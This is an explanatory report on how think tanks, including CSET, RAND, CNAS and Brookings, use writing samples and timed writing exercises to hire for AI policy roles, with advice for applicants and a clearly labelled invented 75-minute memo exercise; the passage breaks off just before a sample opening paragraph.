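# Writing samples and timed writing exercises in think tank hiring for AI policy roles

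## What do think tanks ask applicants to write, and why?

A think tank is a research organisation that tries to influence public policy. Its staff publish reports, brief officials and talk to journalists. Unlike most university researchers, they choose their questions with a government decision in mind. Most think tanks are small, and a 2025 survey cited by Oxford University's careers service in *Think Tanks* found a median of 17 employees worldwide. Several of the larger ones now have teams on artificial intelligence (AI), and a few newer ones work on little else.

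Think tanks judge applicants for research assistant and analyst posts partly by their writing. Some ask for a finished piece with the application, some set a writing exercise later, and some do both.

### The job behind the test

In *Think tank research*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours describes analysts as the most common think tank employees. They collect data, read academic papers, government documents and news, and contribute to the organisation's reports. Research assistants do much the same work in support of a senior researcher, but run more errands.

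The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and security, gave a full list of those errands when it advertised a post on AI risks under the title *Research Assistant / Research Associate, Technology and National Security Program*. The person hired would review literature, help with citations, co-write papers and edit other people's. The same person would also manage budgets, oversee the catering at events, book travel, compile expense reports and write to donors about how the project was going. This mixture is normal. Locke_USA (2021), in *Working at a (DC) policy think tank*, warned that posts devoted mainly to research are rare at junior levels. (Locke_USA is the pen name on a guide by several people with years of policy work in Washington.)

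Much of the writing on the job is short and meant for a reader who has a decision to make. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works only on AI, told applicants in its 2025 posting *Researchers / Senior Researchers* to expect long research projects alongside quick tasks such as policy memos. A policy memo is a short document in which the writer tells a decision-maker what to do about a problem and why. Briefing notes are similar, but they are meant to prepare a busy person for a meeting or a vote, and often don't recommend anything.

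### Four forms of writing

A *writing sample* is a piece the applicant has already written and chooses to submit with the application. In a research analyst posting, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, asks for a sample of at least two pages and accepts class papers. Only a writing sample shows an employer what an applicant can do with months to spare and a free choice of subject, so it is the best place to look for a sustained argument or patient work with sources.

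The reader cannot tell how a writing sample was produced. It may have taken a weekend or a semester, and a supervisor may have rewritten half of it. *Assessment Methods*, a guidance page from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), lists the difficulty of verifying authorship as a drawback. Another drawback is what OPM calls positive bias, which means that applicants send only their best work. OPM also notes that some people have nothing to send, because their earlier jobs involved no report writing or because the reports were sensitive. For example, a government analyst may have written only classified papers.

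A *prompted writing sample* is a piece that the applicant writes for the application, on a question the employer sets, with no enforced time limit. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington group that works on technology policy, used one to choose its interns for summer 2023. In CDT's *Summer 2023 Legal, Policy, Research and Technologist Intern Writing Sample Prompt* (2022), applicants had to write a blog post of at most two pages on what the coronavirus pandemic meant for technology policy. They had to pick one of seven areas, such as health data or content moderation, explain the issue, and then argue for a particular policy.

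CDT said it wanted samples closer to its interns' work, since it publishes many blog posts and asks each intern to draft at least one. It acknowledged that many applicants would never have written a blog post, suggested that they read some of its own, and advised against footnotes. A prompted sample can therefore show whether a newcomer can study an organisation's output and produce a fair example of it, which an old class paper cannot. Every applicant also answers the same brief, though CDT loosened this somewhat by offering seven options. The employer still does not learn how much effort each sample took. CDT recommended no more than 10 hours but could not tell who spent longer.

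A *timed writing exercise* closes that gap. The employer sets a task that the applicant must finish within a fixed period, usually minutes or hours. The United Nations is not a think tank, but it publishes the specification of its drafting test, which gives candidates 50 minutes to read an article or report of about 500 words and write a briefing of about 300. A candidate who passes can typically identify the important facts, draw inferences from them, and suit the style to a specific audience.

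Only a timed exercise reveals how quickly an applicant works. In a discussion in *All of EA applicant's Comments + Replies*, someone with experience of hiring at the company Wave was surprised that any employer would set a test without a time limit, since slower applicants can work longer to reach the same quality. The commenter wrote that the best candidates at Wave were ten times faster than the worst at doing a task to a given standard. This is one person's account from a different industry, but the same reasoning applies to a think tank that has to answer a congressional office by the afternoon.

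Timed exercises leave little room for depth, because a candidate can't read a literature in 50 minutes and 300 words fit only a judgement and one or two reasons. OPM adds that a timed essay provides only one piece of work to judge, and that many experts would rather see several pieces, written without severe time limits and assessed by more than one judge. A time limit also doesn't prove that candidates working at home wrote the piece themselves, because they could use a chatbot.

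A *work test* is any task that imitates part of the job, and a timed writing exercise is one kind. OPM uses the phrase "work sample tests" more loosely, for writing assessments of every sort, including essays that applicants bring from school. Junior staff do much besides drafting. Judging by the CNAS list of duties, an employer could just as reasonably ask an applicant to check a page of citations or plan a roundtable. Open Philanthropy, a funder that hired many researchers, described using two or three work tests in a row. The early ones checked baseline abilities such as writing, and the later ones allowed a wider range of answers so that applicants could show judgement and creativity.

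### Written tasks, prompted essays and two kinds of prompt

An employer that sets a question must also choose what kind to set. *Writing Samples*, an OPM guidance sheet for federal agencies, draws two distinctions that can help with this choice. The first is between a *written task*, in which applicants do a piece of writing typical of the job, and a *prompted essay*, in which they write about a given topic in a set amount of time. Despite its name, a prompted essay is therefore a timed writing exercise, not a prompted writing sample. The second distinction is between a *technical* prompt, which requires some command of the subject and an ability to explain it at the audience's level, and a *general* prompt, which requires no technical knowledge. OPM's examples come from office life.

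| | General prompt | Technical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Written task | Write a memo telling coworkers that they may now telework on any day except Wednesday | Write an email to a hiring manager who has never done a job analysis, explaining what it is, how to do one and why it matters |
| Prompted essay | Has telework made your job easier or harder, and why? | How would you explain job analysis to somebody who knew nothing about it? |

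The subject hardly changes from one row to the next, but the written task adds a particular reader who needs a particular document for a reason. In AI policy, "Should the United States restrict exports of AI chips?" is a prompted essay. It becomes a written task when the applicant has to answer it in a one-page memo to a senator who votes on Thursday and has no technical staff. Both are technical, but the memo is harder to fake with general knowledge because the applicant has to decide what this reader can do and what to leave out.

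OPM says the advantages of written tasks include their closeness to the job, their standard conditions, and applicants' tendency to see them as valid. The drawbacks it lists are that they are expensive to develop and run, and that they rely on a single piece of work. Technical prompts also make it hard to separate writing ability from subject knowledge. An applicant who writes a poor answer about chip exports may be a weak writer, or a good one who has never read about chips. The United Nations format largely avoids this problem by giving every applicant the same 500 words to work from.

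OPM wrote its advice for federal agencies, and private think tanks need not follow it. OPM mainly calls for standardisation, with every candidate given the same question, conditions and amount of time. A self-chosen writing sample cannot be standardised in this way, since each applicant in effect sets their own question.

### Where the writing falls in the hiring sequence

Applicants typically submit an application, take a short screening call, complete an exercise, go through one or more interviews, and then supply references. Nearly every step can involve writing.

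An employer may ask for a writing sample at the application step. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2026 *Policy Analyst* posting, for example, asked for a CV, a cover letter and a sample in which the applicant analyses a complex policy question. CDT also asked for its prompted sample at this step. Timed tests are less common here, but GiveWell, a research nonprofit that evaluates charities, included a 75-minute online test in the application for one analyst post, which applicants had to take in a single sitting. IAPS instead asks for short written answers, with no cover letter, and tells applicants to spend at most two hours on the answers.

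The screening call involves no writing. In Harvard Catalyst's generic interview sequence, human resources makes the call, then the hiring manager interviews the candidate, followed by a panel. OPM cautions that scoring writing takes a great deal of time whichever form an employer chooses, so it makes sense to use the call to narrow the field before setting the main exercise.

In the interviews that follow, the employer can ask how the candidate reached a conclusion in the exercise, which is one of the few practical checks on who wrote it. References usually come last. At the Stanley Center, a policy organisation, every job offer depends on them. A former supervisor can also describe things the documents don't show, such as how much editing the applicant's drafts needed.

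Few employers follow this order exactly, and some change their own order from one post to the next. For its 2025 researcher posts, IAPS used application questions, a written task, an interview and then references, with the option of adding a step of up to an hour before the main task. For its *Policy Director*, a senior post in 2026, it scheduled an interview with senior leaders before the skills assessment and a panel interview after it. The first interview may have come before the assessment because the director would spend much of the time building relationships in Congress and federal agencies.

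GovAI, an AI policy think tank with offices in London and Washington, varies its selection process by programme. Candidates for a 2026 staff post, *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, sent a written submission, and those who passed that stage did a paid remote work test and then interviews. According to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, selected candidates for the three-month fellowship must also take an automated abstract reasoning test, which lasts about 20 minutes, before they can be invited to the paid work test. GovAI probably uses this extra test because it receives nearly 20,000 fellowship applications a year, which would take one person more than 3,000 hours to read at ten minutes each.

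### Why writing weighs so much

Locke_USA's guide contains the most direct evidence on what think tank staff look for. It reports what think tank employees said when they were informally asked which qualifications they most wanted in an entry-level or mid-level applicant. They mentioned writing skills more than anything else. Research experience could be a bonus but was generally not required. The guide doesn't give the number of people asked or a breakdown of their answers, so the finding supports little more than a ranking.

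Other advisers agree. Smart Thinking, a British network of think tanks, tells applicants that many internships and starter roles include a written assessment, which counts for at least as much as the CV. Tufts University's *Writing Samples*, a careers office page, lists research assistant posts at think tanks among the jobs for which employers commonly request samples. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, calls policy memos "the closest thing to a universal currency in policy", because nearly every employer wants proof that an applicant can explain a complex issue clearly and present options. Gordon works at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps people into technology policy jobs. Employers themselves also ask for writing skills. CNAS requires "excellent and efficient writing skills", including self-editing and fact-checking, and IAPS wants people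 who can write concisely for policymakers.

Think tanks ask applicants for writing because their influence depends on it. They have no power to make policy, so they need officials to read and believe what their staff produce. Junior staff write much of that material, and Locke_USA reports that assistants at some think tanks mainly ghostwrite for senior scholars. A scholar who signs an assistant's draft is risking their own reputation, so they need drafts they can trust. A think tank with a staff of 17 may have no editor to catch what the scholar misses.

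A degree is a poor substitute for a writing sample. According to Locke_USA, most postings require only a degree in a relevant field. A doctorate shows that someone can write for other specialists, but writing for a legislator's aide who has ten minutes to read is a different skill.

Writing matters more in some think tank roles than in others. According to 80,000 Hours, some roles require outstanding quantitative ability or years of expertise in one policy area, while in others analysts mainly synthesise and communicate other people's research. 80,000 Hours considers writing and social skills most central to this second kind of role.

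## What do CSET, RAND, CNAS, Brookings and similar employers require?

Employers publish much more about the writing they want with an application than about the tests they set later. Job postings usually list only the documents needed for a complete application, so an employer may set a test that its posting doesn't mention. The main public source on later stages is Glassdoor, where people post anonymous accounts of job interviews. Most of these accounts are a few sentences long, and many leave out the team or the subject of the test. An account of a test shows only that one candidate reports taking it.

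### CSET

CSET's requirements vary by role. For its 2026 research analyst jobs, which closed on 6 July, it asked for a CV, a cover letter and a writing sample of at least two pages, with no maximum length. The sample could be earlier project work or a class paper. The jobs covered frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems), military applications, and the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, but the sample did not have to be on any of these subjects.

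There is no documented timed writing exercise for these posts. CSET's careers page has hiring FAQs and recordings of two information sessions from 2022, one for analysts and one for research fellows. In the analysts' session, CSET went through the application instructions and a panel of its analysts took questions. The recordings are more than four years old, so the current posting is the better guide wherever they differ.

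CSET requires two writing samples from applicants to lead its frontier AI team as a research fellow or senior fellow, according to *Frontier AI Research Lead*, a posting that was still open in October 2026. It prefers that both be policy research the applicant wrote alone, though a class paper is also acceptable. CSET stated the same preference for a research fellow working on national security applications but asked for only one sample, without explaining the difference.

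Applicants for the frontier AI post must also use the cover letter to name a recent development in advanced AI and explain why it matters for policy. This is in effect a very short prompted writing sample, and it requires a judgement about recent events that an old paper can't provide. Applicants who follow the field only loosely will probably struggle to choose a good example.

CSET asks applicants to its data team for code samples. Applicants for data research analyst roles, which sit between the data scientists and the policy researchers, had to send a writing sample and a coding sample by 2 September 2025. CSET accepted a GitHub link for the code. For a data scientist post with a deadline of 1 June 2026, it asked for a code sample but no writing sample. Applicants who passed the phone screen for that post then had to complete a take-home coding exercise, for which CSET gave no time limit.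 The exercise tests programming, so it isn't evidence that CSET gives research analyst applicants a writing test. CSET doesn't ask research analyst applicants for a code sample, but it requires them to know at least one statistical language or program, such as Python or R.

### RAND

In a leaflet on research careers, RAND tells applicants to submit a CV, a cover letter and writing samples. In its employment FAQ, RAND calls the sample "very important in the evaluation of your application" for research and analysis posts.

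RAND prefers unclassified samples because they speed up the review, and it accepts only those through its online form. Applicants whose best work is classified should upload a page that says so.

Later steps at RAND vary by research division or department. For administrative roles, RAND gives a skills assessment as an example. Candidates for research roles may be asked to present to prospective colleagues, and RAND promises them time to prepare. RAND does not mention a writing test for researchers in the FAQ.

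RAND's recent AI policy hiring follows the same pattern. On 3 April, its Center on AI, Security, and Technology advertised a three-year post, *AI Policy Resident* (2026). Applicants had to send a writing sample that demonstrated analytical and communication skills, which could be a journal article, a master's thesis, or a paper written for a course, job or internship. RAND specified no length and mentioned no timed exercise. It is a little surprising that RAND accepted coursework, since the post is not junior. Applicants needed at least a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's degree with five.

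Some candidates for other RAND posts describe tests on the interview day. In Glassdoor's *Policy Analyst Interview* (2024), a candidate in Arlington, Virginia, reported an hour-long phone interview, then a four-hour session with four or five people that ended with an assessment including budgeting and policy analysis. A candidate for a San Francisco post had a half-day of video interviews with seven staff in October 2022, and the first researcher set a "task assessment". In September 2022, a candidate at RAND's office in Cambridge, England, had to prepare a research project for the second interview. The Cambridge candidate also recalled a question about what to do when a project's budget is running low and the work isn't finished, a concern that may explain why an analyst's test would include budgeting.

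None of the three candidates says how long the task was or mentions AI, and it isn't clear that any of them had to write prose. The Arlington assessment could have been a memo, a spreadsheet problem or a discussion.

A candidate for a technical policy researcher role who interviewed in September 2024 reported no writing test. Glassdoor's *Technical Policy Researcher Interview* (2026) describes two half-hour phone calls, then a full day of eight half-hour interviews ending with a 60-minute technical presentation. This account fits the FAQ better than the policy analysts' accounts do. RAND's AI policy posts have no documented timed writing exercise.

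### CNAS

Of the four employers, CNAS asks for the least writing at the start. In its 2025 advertisement for a research assistant on AI risks, CNAS asked for only a cover letter and a CV, and said it might request additional materials and references. *Associate Fellow*, its advertisement for a more senior researcher on AI security, used the same wording.

In a newer posting, online in August 2026, CNAS sought a research assistant or associate to study AI sovereignty, which broadly means countries' efforts to control the AI systems they depend on. CNAS again asked for a cover letter and CV and said it might want more, but it now told applicants not to use AI tools to write or revise their materials.

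CNAS doesn't specify the additional materials, which could include a writing sample or a test, but there is no documented timed exercise at CNAS. Candidates' accounts offer little help, as only five people had rated their interviews on Glassdoor's *Center for a New American Security interview questions* by May 2026. They mostly reported a negative experience and average difficulty.

On its careers page, CNAS invites anyone who can't find a suitable opening to send a CV, a cover letter and two writing samples. These applicants must therefore send more writing than people who answer an advertisement. This is only a hint of what CNAS might request from other candidates later, but it is the best available. In November 2026, the same page listed another research assistant job in CNAS's technology programme, this time for two years.

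### Brookings

The Brookings Institution, a large think tank in Washington, hires technology policy assistants through its Center for Technology Innovation. Brookings' *Research Assistant* (2024), advertised that July, required a writing sample of 500 to 2,000 words along with a cover letter and CV. Brookings set the same range for a research and communications assistant at the centre, who would spend half their time on communications and the centre's blog.

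Many term papers exceed the 2,000-word limit and would have to be cut. The limit suits the job, though, because the research assistant would write briefing memos, talking points for scholars and meeting summaries, which are usually shorter than 20 pages.

The centre's most recent published requirement is in Brookings' *Fall 2026, Research Internship, Center for Technology Innovation (Governance Studies)* (2026), which required applicants to submit a writing sample of no more than five pages by 14 June. Brookings doesn't ask for a sample in every junior job, even within the same research programme. Applicants for Brookings' *Research and Project Assistant*, a 2026 post in education policy, instead had to describe their relevant experience, statistical coding and career plans in the cover letter. The 2024 word limits may therefore not apply to the next technology post.

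Brookings doesn't mention a test in any of these postings, but two people have reported one. On Glassdoor, a candidate who interviewed in May 2017 described a phone screen on a Friday, a writing test over the weekend, and a rejection a week later. The candidate doesn't name the role or say whether the test had a time limit. If the whole weekend was available, the task was closer to a prompted writing sample than to a timed exercise. The account is also more than nine years old.

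The other report is more useful because it is recent and comes from an employee who accepted an offer. The April 2026 entry, in Glassdoor's *Entretien pour Research Assistant* (2026), lists a phone screen, a mock assignment with qualitative and quantitative research, a small group interview, and a final round of three individual conversations. It doesn't give the length of the assignment or the research programme, so it can't show that technology policy applicants do the same. Two other research assistant candidates on the same page report no test. One heard nothing after the phone screen, so wouldn't have reached a test. The other described only a 15-minute virtual interview about past research.

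### Comparable employers

The clearest account of a timed writing exercise concerns a non-research job at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a foreign policy think tank. Glassdoor's *Entrevista para Program Associate* (2019) includes a later entry, from November 2024, by a program associate who accepted an offer. The candidate had three interviews and then a test with a 75-minute limit and five parts, each a sample of the writing the job would involve. The candidate found the test straightforward but the time short.

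Two other CFR candidates for the same role took tests earlier in the process. One took an hour-long test after a short call with human resources in 2022, and the other took a written test by email between a phone screen and an in-person interview in 2019. Three reports over five years make it likely that CFR regularly tests its program associates. They don't show that it tests researchers, and the 2024 candidate was asked in an interview about experience with events.

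The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank on international security, publishes page limits for writing samples. For a post at its Wadhwani AI Center with a deadline of 1 August 2025, CSIS required a sample of up to five pages on a topic related to AI and accepted extracts from longer work. No other employer here required the sample to be about AI. For *Research Assistant or Research Associate* (2025), a junior post on the defence industry, CSIS required three to five pages, with no set subject. A job-board copy of CSIS's *Research Associate / Associate Fellow*, a 2026 post at the AI centre, describes the duties but lists no application materials.

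CSIS candidates on Glassdoor also report tests after the interview. One described taking a writing test after a video interview of about 30 minutes and receiving an offer within two days of submitting it. Another reported a "skill test" after a single interview of similar length and said the process differs by department. Neither entry gives a date, a team or a time limit for the test.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has also worked on AI governance, is more open about its tests. It tells applicants that its process typically includes paid assessment tasks. A candidate who interviewed in Oxford in July 2023 wrote on Glassdoor that they took a short test of probability and logic, then analysed a policy question and wrote a brief report in a paid, timed exercise at home. Rethink Priorities explained the evaluation criteria beforehand. The candidate called the time limit "honesty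 based", which suggests that Rethink Priorities trusted people to stop when their time ran out. An employer learns less about speed from such an exercise than from one with an enforced limit.

The interview that followed was structured, and the candidate received some of the questions in advance. One question was about the evidence for an earlier answer and how confident the candidate was in it.

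Rethink Priorities' *Our Hiring Process* describes a longer sequence for one senior research post. Applicants first answer prompts, which Rethink Priorities scores for qualities including research ability and relevant experience. They then submit a data file from a past project and an article they have written, which tests whether they can explain complex ideas clearly. The third stage is a five-hour task that imitates common projects in the role. Applicants know the separate purposes of the writing sample and the work test.

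Performance in these stages can affect which role a candidate is offered, as well as whether they are hired. When Rethink Priorities recruited for a post on compute governance (policy on the computing power behind AI), it planned to offer either a researcher or a research assistant role, depending on the candidate's experience and results in the hiring process.

GovAI uses its paid remote work test for operations hiring as well as for fellows and research managers. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist*, an operations posting, places the test at the same stage, between the written application and the interview. GovAI's *Research Scholar* shares one application form with the more senior research fellow post, so applicants for its research posts can save some effort at the first stage. IAPS, which also sets its researchers a written task, recruited through Rethink Priorities' careers site in 2024, as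 Rethink Priorities' *Researcher / Senior Researcher* shows. This may partly explain why their methods are similar.

A single writing sample of three to five pages and no more than 2,000 words would meet every length limit that CSET, Brookings and CSIS set in these postings. RAND states no limit. For the CSIS AI centre, the sample would also have to be about AI. The tests have no such common standard, and the table gives a time only where an employer or candidate has stated one.

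| Employer and role | Form | Stage | Length | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, research analyst, 2026 | Writing sample | Application | At least 2 pages | Employer |
| CSET, frontier AI lead, 2026 | Two writing samples and a set question in the cover letter | Application | At least 2 pages per sample | Employer |
| CSET, data research analyst, 2025 | Writing sample and coding sample | Application | At least 2 pages of writing | Employer |
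| CSET, data scientist, 2026 | Code sample, then take-home coding exercise | Application, then after phone screen | Not stated | Employer |
| RAND, AI policy resident, 2026 | Writing sample | Application | Not stated | Employer, on a job board |
| RAND, policy analyst, 2024 | Assessment with budgeting and policy analysis | End of interview session | Not stated | Candidate, on Glassdoor |
| CNAS, AI research assistant, 2025 | Cover letter and CV, with more on request | Application | Not stated | Employer |
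| CNAS, speculative applicants, 2026 | Two writing samples | Application | Not stated | Employer |
| Brookings, technology research assistant, 2024 | Writing sample | Application | 500 to 2,000 words | Employer |
| Brookings, technology policy intern, 2026 | Writing sample | Application | Up to 5 pages | Employer |
| Brookings, role not given, 2017 | Writing test | After phone screen | Over a weekend | Candidate, on Glassdoor |
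| Brookings, research assistant, 2026 | Mock assignment | After phone screen | Not stated | Employee, on Glassdoor |
| CFR, program associate, 2024 | Timed writing exercise in five parts | After final interview | 75 minutes | Employee, on Glassdoor |
| CSIS, AI centre post, 2025 | Writing sample on AI | Application | Up to 5 pages | Employer |
| CSIS, research assistant or associate, 2025 | Writing sample | Application | 3 to 5 pages | Employer |
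| CSIS, role not given, undated | Writing test | After interview | Not stated | Candidate, on Glassdoor |
| Rethink Priorities, role not given, 2023 | Paid, timed writing exercise | Before structured interview | Not stated | Candidate, on Glassdoor |
| Rethink Priorities, senior research post, undated | Article and data file, then work test | Second and third stages | 5 hours for the work test | Employer |
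| GovAI, hiring specialist, undated | Paid remote work test | After written application | Not stated | Employer |
| IAPS, researcher, 2025 | Short written answers, then written task | Application, then before interview | Up to 2 hours for the answers | Employer |

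## How should an applicant prepare?

Job postings rarely describe later tests, so applicants should start by finding out what form the test takes. In *How to actually get a job*, 80,000 Hours advises people facing a standardised hiring process to learn exactly what it involves and practise that. It says the most useful step is to talk to someone who recently went through the process. A research assistant who joined last year can usually say whether the test was a one-hour memo or a weekend assignment.

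Many think tanks are too small to have a standardised hiring process. For such employers, 80,000 Hours suggests doing some of the job before being asked. An applicant might spend a weekend on a problem the organisation faces and write a couple of pages on how to solve it. In AI policy, that could be a two-page memo on a bill the think tank is following, which the applicant could then use as a writing sample.

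80,000 Hours' review of think tank careers is less helpful on tests because it doesn't discuss writing tests. 80,000 Hours advises readers to keep a blog or publish articles, and to go to think tanks' events and get to know the staff, because think tanks often hire on reputation and recommendations. It labels the review a "shallow investigation", which included interviews with three think tank employees, and refers readers to *Working at a DC think tank*, a guide on the Emerging Tech Policy Careers website. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs that site and was still directing readers to the guide in 2026, so applicants should check it for anything newer than the 2021 guide to Washington think tanks.

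### Choosing a writing sample

A writing sample should resemble the writing done in the job, according to both the 2021 guide and Gordon in the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* newsletter. Gordon calls a policy brief or blog post "often the price of admission" at think tanks and recommends putting serious effort into one or two good pieces.

Washington University's Career Center tells students to look through an employer's blog, publications and social media to find out which formats it uses. One of the centre's counsellors described a student who reformatted an academic paper as a blog post and sent it with an internship application. The organisation gave her the internship and published the post.

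The same counsellors want the subject to be close to the employer's work, though it needn't match exactly. They suggest that a student applying to an environmental group could build on a paper about systemic racism to write about environmental racism. Similarly, someone with a paper on drug approval could write about how drug approval might inform the testing of AI models.

The 2021 guide told applicants not to send an academic paper unless they had nothing else, because the sample should show that they can write for policy readers. CSET accepts class papers from research analyst applicants, so those whose best work is a class paper can safely send it there. It may impress less than the policy briefs that other applicants may be sending.

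A class paper can also be a policy memo. Both Washington University counsellors teach courses that require policy memos, and a memo from such a course would satisfy both CSET and the guide. The counsellors add that some think tanks write for academic readers, and that an ordinary class paper is the right choice for those. An applicant can check who a team writes for by reading two or three of its recent publications.

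*Policy*, a career guide from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that employers want people who care enough about a subject to write more than their assigned papers, and that sole-authored writing online is the clearest way to show it. The guide's author built a career on an online newsletter and admits that the advice is biased towards personal experience. TechCongress (2025), which places technologists in congressional offices, also advises writing early and often about technology policy, but does not insist on a newsletter.

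Advice varies more on where to publish. The 2021 guide suggested that more senior researchers try well-known outlets such as *War on the Rocks* or *Lawfare*. ChinaTalk tells early-career readers not to bother with *Foreign Affairs*, because its editors would flatten their prose and young government staff probably don't pay for many subscriptions. It also discourages spending much time on student publications unless they allow reposting, whereas Washington University's counsellors recommend them as a way to build a portfolio. For a writing sample, the outlet probably matters less than the quality of the piece. A heavily edited article may be a worse choice than a blog post, since the employer can't tell which sentences the editor wrote.

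A sole-authored sample is the safer option. CSET prefers one for research fellows, and a reader learns more about the applicant from work they wrote alone. Washington University's counsellors say co-authored work isn't disqualifying if the applicant explains who did what, and they suggest highlighting the applicant's own passages. The explanation can be one line at the top, such as "I wrote sections 2 and 4 and analysed the survey data".

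Applicants should keep to the employer's length limit, but the counsellors warn that an employer who asks for five pages may stop reading after one, so the first paragraph has to make the subject and its importance clear. They also recommend a short note of context, which should name the course and assignment if the sample is a class paper, or explain what the applicant left out and why they chose that part if it is an extract. Someone else should proofread the sample, and an applicant who can't find a reader should print it and read it aloud slowly.

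### Turning a class paper into a policy piece

Professors read papers mainly to assess what a student has learned, and they reward an argument that builds over many pages, while policy readers want the conclusion at once. Adeel and Shapiro, in *Research Meets Policy*, therefore tell researchers to put their findings first, starting with the strongest conclusion, and to give more space to interpretation than to methods. They also recommend suggesting possible actions and different scenarios.

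In the Horizon Institute for Public Service interview *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, who runs an organisation that works on energy poverty, described what he read at the State Department. His think tank colleagues had written papers full of regression tables, but he never saw one while he was there. He received summaries, usually a page or less, with the minimum he needed to know to make a decision. Most of his policy work now consists of one- and two-page memos, each for a particular person.

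Suppose a student has a 20-page paper on why police departments in three cities bought facial recognition systems. Its thesis is that "adoption reflects institutional imitation rather than demonstrated need". The student should first pick a reader who can act on the findings, such as a city councillor who will vote on renewing the contract. The thesis could then become a recommendation: "The council should make the police test the system's accuracy before it renews the contract, because none of the three departments tested theirs before buying."

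That sentence belongs in the first paragraph. The student can cut the literature review to a sentence or remove it, and one sentence on methods is enough to tell the councillor how the student knows. The student will also have to add things the professor never asked for, such as the cost of testing, the likely objection from the police and what the council could do instead. Starting a new document is usually quicker than cutting down the old one.

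Applicants should also cut jargon, because policy readers are busy and want concrete advice. For example, "institutional imitation" might become "copying other cities". *From ivory tower to solving real-life problems*, advice from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, attributes much jargon to writers' fear that their peers will find plain explanations shallow.

### Reading an employer's prompt

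CDT's prompt for its summer 2023 interns is a good one to practise on because its instructions are so detailed. CDT asked applicants to "briefly explain" their chosen issue and illustrate one or two legal, policy or technical considerations "in more detail" before arguing for a policy. The two pages had to include a title and use 1.5 line spacing.

Two pages at that spacing hold roughly 700 to 800 words. Given the words "briefly" and "in more detail", an applicant might spend about 150 words on the explanation, 400 on the considerations and 200 on the argument, which leaves no room for a third consideration. An applicant who chose health data might explain that employers were collecting vaccination records, examine whether privacy law covered them, and argue for a deadline to delete them.

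When a prompt lets applicants choose a subject, their own expertise is the best guide. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists in government, gives finalists for its fellowship a week to write a one-page policy memo. On the AAAS website, a former fellow advises applicants to stay within their own field rather than write what the committee might want to hear.

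Applicants didn't need to use all of CDT's ten-hour limit, since CDT also said they probably shouldn't spend much more time than they would on a thoughtful cover letter. It suggested technology news sites as a starting point, so a literature review wasn't necessary. Three hours of reading, three of drafting and an hour of editing the next day would have been a reasonable effort.

### Practising for a timed exercise

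HM Treasury's *Application Advice* contains some of the most practical tips on preparing for a timed exercise, although it is for graduates applying to Britain's finance ministry. In the ministry's exercise, candidates receive a booklet on an unfamiliar topic, summarise it and recommend one of its options. The guide suggests practising by summarising news articles, policy papers or research papers against a time limit. Candidates should ask whether each point matters to the topic, whether they need to consider other viewpoints, and whether they could reach a position and justify it. A think tank applicant could start with the 50 minutes that the United Nations allows for its short briefing, and then reduce the time.

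Applicants should also read the employer's recent work before the test. In 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, a staff member recalls helping to hire an editor at the funder Coefficient Giving in 2025. Several applicants praised the funder's work in areas it hadn't funded since 2017 or had never funded, and the hiring team treated this as a red flag.

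During the test, the candidate should read the prompt slowly and write down who the reader is, what that person has to decide and when. If the prompt names no reader, the candidate can choose one and say so in the first line. The same 80,000 Hours writer has seen many smart people fail to follow simple instructions. They exceeded the word count, forgot to share the document, revealed their names in anonymous tests or didn't flag their uncertainties.

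The recommendation usually belongs at the top, as in a policy memo, but HM Treasury asks for an introduction that summarises the background, then the options, and then the chosen recommendation with its justification. An applicant should follow the employer's structure if there is one, and otherwise put the recommendation first.

Candidates sometimes hedge because they fear choosing the wrong policy. HM Treasury tells candidates that there are no right or wrong recommendations, and the University of Oxford's *Psychometric and aptitude tests* gives similar advice about case studies. Recruiters are often more interested in how candidates analyse information and justify a conclusion than in which option they choose. A candidate should therefore take a position and be precise about its weak points. ChinaTalk recommends marking which claims the writer is more or less confident about. A specific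 caveat such as "this estimate relies on one company's figures" is more useful than "more research is needed" because it shows the reader what to check. Moss, who hires for his own organisation, says that candidates do well when they know the material but recognise that they aren't yet experts.

There is no time for formal references in a timed exercise. The quickest method is to name the source in the sentence and paste a link, as CDT asks its bloggers to do. Adding the link while writing the sentence saves going back for it later. If a figure would take too long to determine, 80,000 Hours recommends using an estimate and explaining it in a comment, provided the test allows comments. Many employers deliberately set more work than candidates can finish, so someone who runs out of time should add a note on what they prioritised and what they would do next.

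HM Treasury advises candidates to decide at the start how to split their time between reading and writing. They should also reserve time for editing. The 80,000 Hours writer thinks that in a test of several hours, ten minutes of review are worth more than ten extra minutes of work. Rules on AI tools vary, so applicants should check them before they begin.

### An invented 75-minute exercise

The following exercise and the bill in it are invented. The time limit is the one a successful candidate reported for the Council on Foreign Relations test.

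> A senator must decide by Thursday whether to co-sponsor a bill on reporting AI incidents. She has no technical staff and worries about the burden on small businesses. Using the attached two-page summary and no more than two other sources, write her a memo of up to 500 words recommending what she should do. Say what would change your mind. You have 75 minutes.

According to the invented summary, any company that develops or uses AI would have to report a "serious incident" to a federal agency within 72 hours. The definition includes any malfunction that interrupts a service to customers. A candidate could divide the time like this:

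| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Read the prompt twice. Note the reader, the decision, the word limit and the request to say what would change your mind |
| 5–17 | Read the summary and mark whatever affects small businesses or the decision to co-sponsor |
| 17–27 | Look for up to two outside sources and save the links |
| 27–33 | Write the recommendation in one sentence, then list the reasons and the best objection |
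| 33–58 | Draft the memo |
| 58–63 | Add links, label estimates and flag anything unchecked |
| 63–73 | Reread as the senator would, cut to 500 words and check every number |
| 73–75 | Check the sharing settings and submit |

The plan allows 25 minutes for drafting, or 20 words a minute. That pace is manageable if the candidate has already decided what to recommend, but difficult otherwise. A candidate who has found nothing useful by minute 27 should stop searching and rely on the summary.

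Here is a weak opening paragraph:

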